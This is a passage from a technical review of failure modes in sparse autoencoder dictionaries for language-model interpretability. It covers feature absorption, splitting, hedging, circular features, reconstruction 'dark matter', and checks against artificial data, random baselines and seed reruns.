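A dictionary with one latent for $p$ and one for $c$ reconstructs all three exactly. On $p + c$ both latents have the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 (times $\lambda$). If a latent with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt2$, which also has length 1, replaces the $c$ latent, it can reconstruct $p + c$ by itself with a value of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41 (times $\lambda$). The $p$ latent must be 0 on these inputs, or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice.

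A ReLU encoder can do this perfectly. Give the two latents the encoder vectors

$$u_1 = p - c, \qquad u_2 = \sqrt2\, c$$

On $p$ their scores are 1 and 0, and on $p + c$ they are 0 and $\sqrt2$. The reconstruction is as good as before, and the loss is lower by $0.59\lambda$ every time the child appears. Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the $p$ latent's score on $p + c$ drops to $1 - \delta$ and the other latent makes up the difference, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which keeps falling from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

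The result is a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not fire on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Superposition isn't the cause, since the two directions are perpendicular. Removing the L1 penalty doesn't help. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, point out that under TopK the separate latents use two of the $k$ places and the combined latent uses only one, which leaves a place free for reconstructing something else.

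Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting, with four perpendicular features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they appeared independently. When one feature appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still correct.

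They then looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's published dictionaries. They showed the model words followed by their first letters, and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word. For each probe, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it. One latent in layer 3 had an F1 score of 0.81 for identifying words that start with S. (F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases the latent fires on.) It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

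The "short" latent is only slightly aligned with the S probe. Its cosine with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction. Shi and colleagues report that ablating it lowered the model's score for the letter S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it. So for this word, the model's information about the first letter came through a latent that anyone reading labels would have taken to represent the word "short".

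To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive. They then estimated the effect of ablating each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

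Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, with average rates of up to about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their metric probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. However, they chose its thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has reported a false-positive rate. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token. All these rates are for spelling features, so they are weak evidence of how often absorption affects abstract features.

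A user is unlikely to notice absorption by reading a latent's strongest examples, because they all start with S. Searching for missed cases reveals it, but this requires labelled data or a probe. A mismatch between the latent's encoder and decoder vectors is easier to check for and hints at absorption, though it can have other causes. In the worked example, the parent latent has the decoder vector $p$ but the encoder vector $p - c$.

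Ablation gives misleading results on an absorbed feature. Deleting the $p$ latent leaves $p$ untouched whenever $c$ is present, and deleting the combined latent removes $p$ along with $c$. This is a bigger problem in a search for shards, because an absorbed latent is active in some situations and inactive in others, as a shard is expected to be. The sparsity penalty alone could cause the inactivity. A researcher who finds such a latent should use a probe to check whether the feature is still present in the activations where the latent is off.

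### Splitting

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, recalls an example from Bricken and colleagues' work of what researchers call splitting. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. Larger dictionaries had no latent for base64 as a whole, and instead had separate latents for its digits, its letters, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

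Chanin and colleagues detect feature splitting by training a classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count a split. In one dictionary, for example, "starts with L" had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. Such a split does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail could be useful.

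A dictionary can split a feature even when the feature has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They found that a property of word order with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

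Splitting can make a single component look like many. A general pull towards juice might appear as one latent for juice in a cup, another for juice in a pouch and so on. Ablating any one of them would affect behaviour only in its own situation, so the pull would look like a set of narrow, context-dependent shards. Researchers therefore need to test groups of related latents together before concluding that they are separate components.

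### Why the best dictionary breaks up hierarchies

Dorrell's theory suggests that absorption and splitting are not just signs of poor training. The theory leaves out the encoder, assumes that every input gets the best possible latent values, and describes what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can lower its L1 loss.

One of the resulting conditions concerns pairs of latents. Take a latent $i$ and consider only the inputs on which it is off. Rescale the other latent, $j$, by subtracting its average and dividing by the size of its lowest value, so that "off" becomes $-1$. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, then

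$$\min_{i\ \text{off}} \tilde z_j \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{i\ \text{off}} \tilde z_j$$

where $\tilde z_j$ is the rescaled value. Two unrelated features pass easily. If $j$ is simply present or absent, appears on fewer than half of inputs and has nothing to do with $i$, then $\tilde z_j$ ranges from $-1$ to above 1 while $i$ is off, and any angle is allowed.

Now let $i$ be "dog" and $j$ be "labrador". When no dog is present, there is no labrador, so $\tilde z_j$ is always $-1$. The condition becomes $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents have the same direction. At every other angle, even a right angle, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for a parent and its child.

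A sparse dictionary can turn a hierarchy of features into categories that never overlap in two ways. It can replace "dog" with a latent for every breed, which is called splitting. Or it can keep a "dog" latent that fires only on breeds without a latent of their own, which is called absorption.

Extra latents make this worse. When two latents with different directions are active on one input, a single latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. If the two latents are perpendicular and each has an activation of 1, the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. Dorrell shows that with no limit on dictionary size, one optimal solution gives every input its own latent. Fewer latents can be enough if some inputs lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias, or so close to the bias that encoding them would add more penalty than it saves in reconstruction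 error. Splitting can therefore continue as long as the data contains new directions.

Dorrell tested the theory's prediction in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small with English web text, and no pair among 3,700 frequently active latents broke the condition. Some pairs did when the same SAE ran on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, and the violations were mostly hierarchies that the new text had created. For example, one latent responded to stray spaces in prose and another to islands and beaches, but in code the first fired on indentation in general and the second only on deeper indentation. Counting such pairs is an easy way to check whether a dictionary suits a new kind of text, such as transcripts of a model acting as an agent.

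The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to the plain L1 problem, so designs with other losses may not be subject to them. Even so, they mean that the absence of a broad latent from a standard dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

### Hedging

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. Take $p$ and $c$ again, but allow only one latent. Ideally it would represent $p$ and ignore $c$. Suppose instead that its direction is tilted towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$. If $p$ occurs alone with probability $a$ and together with $c$ with probability $b$, the average squared error is

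$$E(\theta) = a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

This is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$, so the best $\theta$ is zero only if the child never appears. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the best direction is $p$ plus about $0.24\,c$, which lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.038. The latent reconstructs $p$ alone slightly less accurately, but this is outweighed by the improvement when both are present.

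Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-latent SAE on data with these probabilities, and the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent. They call this hedging. Unlike absorption, it comes from the reconstruction error, and raising the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second. If they tend to occur together, the latent also mixes them, but a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this.

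A hedged latent is hard to spot because its encoder and decoder match and its strongest examples fit its label. To test for hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the enlarged and the original version. If an old latent had partly represented a missing feature, its direction should shift once that feature has its own latent. After subtracting the shift expected by chance, hedging on Gemma 2 2B was far worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute used to link them.

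Since even very large dictionaries appear to miss features, Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal in language models. Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so no width avoids both problems. Choosing L0 is also difficult. Shi and colleagues reported in 2026 that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and form a different kind of mixture when it is too high, and that many commonly used dictionaries have it too low.

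A merged latent is a mistake only if the network itself keeps the features separate. Shi and colleagues point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features, in which case the dictionary would be right to do so too. This complicates the search for shards, because two tendencies that training shaped in similar situations would often be active together. If ablating one latent weakened both, the network might have a single component, or the dictionary might have merged two. Training a wider dictionary to see whether the latent splits would help only a little, because wider dictionaries also split things that belong together.

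### Latents are not canonical units

If dictionaries of different sizes disagree, the latents of a large one may be the real units and those of a small one rough groupings. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose findings Shi and colleagues summarise, tested this idea. Leask and colleagues called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger one trained on the same activations. Latents unlike anything already in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions, and adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10 per cent. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information, rather than just describing all of it more coarsely.

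Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work using this technique, in which a latent for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

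The loss gives reason to expect such compounds. If red things and triangles often occur together, a latent for red triangles adds 1.41 to the loss, while separate latents for "red" and "triangle" add 2. The meta-SAE is weaker evidence about the network, though, because it is also a sparse dictionary, with the same tendency to produce units that lower the loss. Leask and colleagues did not intervene on its parts to see whether the network uses them. They showed that the larger dictionary's latents are not atomic, but did not identify the atomic units.

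The number of components found in a network therefore depends on the dictionary size and, to some extent, on the random seed. One latent in a small dictionary, twelve in a large one and four meta-latents could all describe the same part of the network. A claim to have found a shard should still hold with a different dictionary, which is easier to achieve if the claim is about the effect of an intervention rather than the identity of a latent.

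### Repairing the training objective

The Matryoshka design, the best-known repair, works well against absorption. Its first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a general latent that failed to activate on particular cases would make those reconstructions worse. But the early groups of latents are in effect small dictionaries, which makes them prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) argues that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

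Chanin and colleagues also noticed that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder vector and absorption subtracts some, so with a suitable mixture the two effects might cancel out. They multiplied the loss of each nested group by a coefficient. In a toy hierarchy, a coefficient of 0.25 on the inner group gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they reduced the coefficient by the same factor at each step inwards and trained ten SAEs for each factor they tried. SAEs with a factor of about 0.75 were better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with a few latents and at removing one concept without harming others. Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain why these SAEs did not do best at removing spurious correlations. They also show that one coefficient cannot always balance every feature.

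C²R (Cross-sample Consistency Regularization) instead penalises pairs of latents. Jin and colleagues pair each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar to its own. The penalty depends on that similarity and on the sum of the two latents' activities, where a latent's activity is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch.

Suppose a batch has four inputs with $p$ alone and one with $p + c$. The total L1 penalty is 6 with separate latents and 5.41 with absorption, so it favours absorption. The activity measure instead favours separate latents, for which it is $\sqrt5 + 1 \approx 3.24$, compared with $2 + \sqrt2 \approx 3.41$ for absorption. The similarity weight adds to this advantage because it is zero for perpendicular directions and positive once one latent has absorbed part of the other. The guarantee depends on the parent often appearing without the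 child, and Jin and colleagues found that their condition for it held in 88 per cent of the absorbing pairs they checked.

Researchers compared several designs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five training runs each. OrtSAE, a 2025 design, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of the latents' activity.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per first-letter concept | Average similarity to nearest latent | Preservation of the model's output |
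|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

C²R cuts absorption by about two-thirds without visibly worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka's absorption is lower still, and its score for preserving the model's output is only 0.003 worse, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R's absorption as the best in this comparison. C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between runs. The similarity column is weak evidence for either method, because both train directly against similarity. On tests that delete or alter latents, C²R was about as good as Matryoshka at removing spurious correlations and at targeting single concepts, and about level with plain BatchTopK on RAVEL. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R could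 also push apart features that really do have similar directions in the network.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a reusable core of latents. After each training run, they ranked the most general latents by their estimated influence on the model's next-token loss, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the total, and started a new run with those latents' encoder vectors fixed. After seven rounds, 197 of about 65,000 latents remained in the core, and new SAEs built around it improved on several benchmark scores. A small, influential core would be a convenient place to look for components that steer behaviour, but these latents persisted partly because the procedure copied them from run to run. Their survival shows that they stayed useful, but doesn't show that independent training would find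 them again.

### Circles and other features with several dimensions

These repairs still give each latent a single direction. Some features seem to need more than one, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

Suppose a feature can be any point on a circle of radius 1. If the angle between a point and a latent's direction is $\varphi$, reconstructing the point with that latent alone leaves an error of at least $\sin\varphi$. To keep the error below 0.1 with one active latent, every point must be within about 5.7 degrees of some latent's direction, which takes 32 latents. Two perpendicular latents could describe the whole circle exactly if their values could be negative. But for a point at 45 degrees to both, that description has an L1 penalty of 1.41, compared with 1 for a single latent pointing directly at it, so the penalty again leads to splitting.

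Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that if a feature has $d$ dimensions and only one latent may be active, the number of latents needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Halving the error doubles this minimum for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere. They also show that the L1 loss makes the compact description unstable, because adding a direction between the existing ones always lowers the loss.

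A user would see this as a family of latents that each respond to a narrow range of values. Shi and colleagues describe a test on Llama 3.1 8B by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in which latents for years specialised in particular decades or final digits. All five SAE designs needed far more latents than the feature had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues could regroup the latents for days, colours and temperatures by checking which ones fired together, but not by comparing decoder directions.

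Dalili and Mahdavi's proposed fix, SASA, replaces each latent's direction with a small group of directions. The encoder ranks whole groups by their total activity and keeps the strongest few. SASA doesn't penalize individual values inside a group, so a feature can spread over two directions without an extra penalty. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within a group.

Among designs trained on the same GPT-2 data with the same budget, absorption was 0.114 for TopK and 0.046 for SASA. Their automated interpretability was about equal, and SASA's explained variance was slightly lower, at 98.9 per cent against 99.3. A larger reported drop in absorption on GPT-2, from 37 to 7 per cent, comes from a comparison with an SAE that other researchers had trained differently. In the clearest example, a single group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons, and kept the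 seasons in their cyclical order. Earlier work had needed 35 latents for the days, months and years alone.

It's unclear whether this makes components more separable. Deleting the group would remove an entire feature, which deleting one of 35 latents can't do. But it would remove days, months, years and seasons together, and SASA provides no labelled axes within a group for altering only one of them. Dalili and Mahdavi leave steering with these groups to future work. A clean shape also doesn't prove that the network uses it. GPT-2 small has clean circles for days and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly in experiments that Shi and colleagues review.

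### Structure that an encoder's form rules out

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent also cannot single out a middle range of a direction's strength. It fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so the inputs that trigger it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the strength of one direction runs from 0 to 3 and the network behaves differently between 1 and 2. A latent that reads this direction and starts firing at 1 will keep firing above 2. If a network coded a goal by magnitude in this way, a list of which latents are on would not reveal the goal.

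In most designs, latents also can't take negative values, so a quantity that varies in both directions around a middle value may be split between two latents. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Dorrell explains, found latents in Gemma 2 that were active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens and came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative values. In Dorrell's analysis of a single varying quantity, the best dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposed pair otherwise. Two frequently active latents with opposite directions may therefore represent one variable, in which case ablating one of them would remove only half of the variable's range.

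A dictionary can contain the correct direction for a feature while its encoder fails to detect that feature. Shi and colleagues cite a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which dictionaries contained close matches for 22 known features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 never did. Comparing directions alone would have counted all of these latents as successes, even though ablating a latent that doesn't fire has no effect.

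### Dark matter

Researchers call the reconstruction error, $x - \hat x$, "dark matter". Some of it comes from known faults such as shrinkage and dead latents, and some from features too rare for the dictionary to learn. If these were the only causes, larger dictionaries should eventually remove nearly all of it.

Measurements suggest otherwise. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance, as Shi and colleagues report, with

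$$0.186 + 2.708\, M^{-0.317}$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. This gives about 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million, and it never drops below 18.6 per cent. The floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, so it doesn't prove that the remainder is irreducible. Gao and colleagues, whose fits also needed a constant term, compared real activations with random noise, which has no sparse structure to find. Going by their exponents, a dictionary ten times as wide would cut the error by about 45 per cent on GPT-2 small's activations but by only 9 per cent on noise. The constant term may therefore come from a dense, noise-like part of the activations.

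The error is partly predictable, however. Engels and colleagues could predict part of it from the activation with a linear formula, with an average $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. They predicted its size much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Small and large dictionaries also largely reconstruct the same tokens badly. A dictionary can therefore score reasonably well on average while consistently failing in particular situations, and a component active only in those situations would be easy to miss.

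The part of the activations that a dictionary omits, its reconstruction error, also affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Marks and colleagues (2025), who tried to explain model behaviours as circuits of latents and found that removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted those circuits. In intervention experiments, researchers often add the error back so that the rest of the model runs normally, as Chanin and colleagues did in their spelling tests. This keeps the comparison fair, but deleting a latent then leaves intact any part of the feature that is in the error. If a behaviour survives the deletion of every latent that seems relevant, the network may have a backup elsewhere, or the dictionary may never have captured the whole component. Training a probe for the feature on the error alone would help distinguish these explanations.

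## Checking learned features against repeat runs and random controls

Faults in a single dictionary are hard to detect, because an absorbed or merged latent can reconstruct well and have a convincing label. Researchers therefore compare dictionaries with artificial data whose features they chose, with dictionaries or networks that have random weights, and with dictionaries trained in the same way from a different random start. Anyone claiming to have found a shard needs these comparisons, because a search through tens of thousands of latents will probably find one that fits the claim.

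### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, with about 20 features active in each activation. They trained SAEs of four designs on this data, using 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the true values, which are unknown for a real network.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents on each input, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct well with the wrong directions.

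In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all appearances, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data without finding most of the features. The remaining features hardly affect the loss, but they would include any component that acts only in rare situations.

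The test is hard because 20 random directions are active in 100 dimensions, and their overlaps add a lot of noise to every latent's score. Even an encoder with exactly the right directions would score dozens of absent features above a typical present one. But this noise can't fully explain why the three designs failed, since TopK found nearly all the directions when the features were equally common.

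Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a real dictionary probably has fewer latents than the model has features. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best, despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They used accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features, which gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' decision to keep the encoder weak.

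Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was highest for TopK (0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100) and lowest for Matryoshka (0.31 and 0.38). The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so testing a design with the settings one plans to use is safer than trusting either ranking. A design that fails on data made of sparse directions is unlikely to work on a real network, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work, because a network's features may not be simple directions.

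Known features can also show whether a benchmark score measures what it should. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several SAEBench scores and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents, which would wrongly suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal was negatively correlated with true quality when the test deleted many latents. Much of the evidence that Matryoshka and similar designs separate concepts better came from these two scores and is now weaker.

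Other scores are sound but noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin evaluated one Gemma 2 2B dictionary five times with different random seeds and calculated how much two scores, each from a single evaluation, must differ before the difference is reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. Similar designs often differ by less than these amounts.

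### Dictionaries with random parts

If a high score shows that training found real features, an SAE that can't learn them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of restricted SAE on real activations to test this:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the vectors that detect each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
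- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They report that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which they measured with RAVEL. But these figures use whichever baseline did best on each score. The averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, show that no single baseline kept up on everything:

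| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across both models and all the layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better than the random control in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal. Trained SAEs are usually better, but by less than one would expect if their scores came from finding the network's features.

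The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. On Llama 3 8B, a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. Similar scores in these two cases mean only that no dictionary could make the edits. At layer 12, where the trained SAE could make them, a fully frozen decoder did only slightly better than doing nothing.

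The soft-frozen decoder is therefore the most important baseline, and it isn't as random as its name suggests. Let $w$ be a latent's starting direction and $f$ a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The rule allows training to move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6, which is plenty for an edit to work.

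Their own tests with stricter limits support the same conclusion. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, which they take as a sign that the score doesn't depend on learned directions. Yet at 0.95 a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, and when they froze the same kind of random directions completely, the score fell to 0.56. The small movement allowed at 0.95 therefore seems to account for most of the gain over frozen directions. Probing scores hardly changed, even with a completely frozen decoder, presumably because a probe uses the latents' values and the encoder that computes them was still trained.

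The soft-frozen results show that an SAE can score well without any latent pointing closely along a feature. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs often end up this way too. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most dictionary directions were still close to where they had started. They call this "lazy training" but don't claim to have confirmed it. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. This matters to someone looking for separable components because a latent may have an accurate label and a useful effect even though much of its direction is left over from random initialization. Steering with such a latent would also push the network along that arbitrary part.

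### Networks with random weights

Researchers can also randomise the network and train an ordinary SAE on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

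Automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to nearly chance level only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the scores were similar because a random network still gives the word "juice" the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "juice", and a language model can easily describe when that latent fires. Heap and colleagues also built toy models in which random networks preserve or add to the sparse structure in their input, but they left open which of these happens in transformers.

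The trained and randomised models did have different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models most latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything, particularly if the label names a word. A latent that fires on many different phrasings of a situation is better evidence, though it still needs to be compared with latents from the randomised network.

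### Training again from a different start

Random controls test whether a whole dictionary's scores are meaningful. Researchers check whether a particular latent is an accident by retraining the SAE with a different random seed and looking for the latent in the new dictionary.

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing them across runs requires a way of matching them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They applied it separately to the decoder vectors and the encoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses nearly the same rule, and also reports a looser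 measure, the share of latents with any counterpart above 0.7. Comparisons between papers should account for which measure each one used.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Two runs shared 30 per cent of their latents in dictionaries of 131,000 for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent in dictionaries of 32,768 for Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in a second dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations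 rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a match and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. By this standard, 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. These latents look much more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

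To see how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often and more weakly. Removing the unstable ones barely changed explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. These effects are averages over ordinary text, so they could hide a component that matters only in one rare situation. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. 39 per cent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

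The design of the SAE makes a large difference to stability, as these results for 16,384 latents show:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

TopK did poorly on stability, even though it was best at recovering features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. ReLU with L1 is the most stable, but it reconstructs less well, and its loss reliably leads to absorption. Training can produce the same systematic error with every seed, so a latent that reappears in all 96 runs may still misrepresent the network.

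With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2 per cent of BatchTopK latents had a strict match, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million tokens. A dictionary can therefore look fully trained by the usual scores well before its individual latents stabilise.

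Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of latents that were stable across repeat runs fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high.

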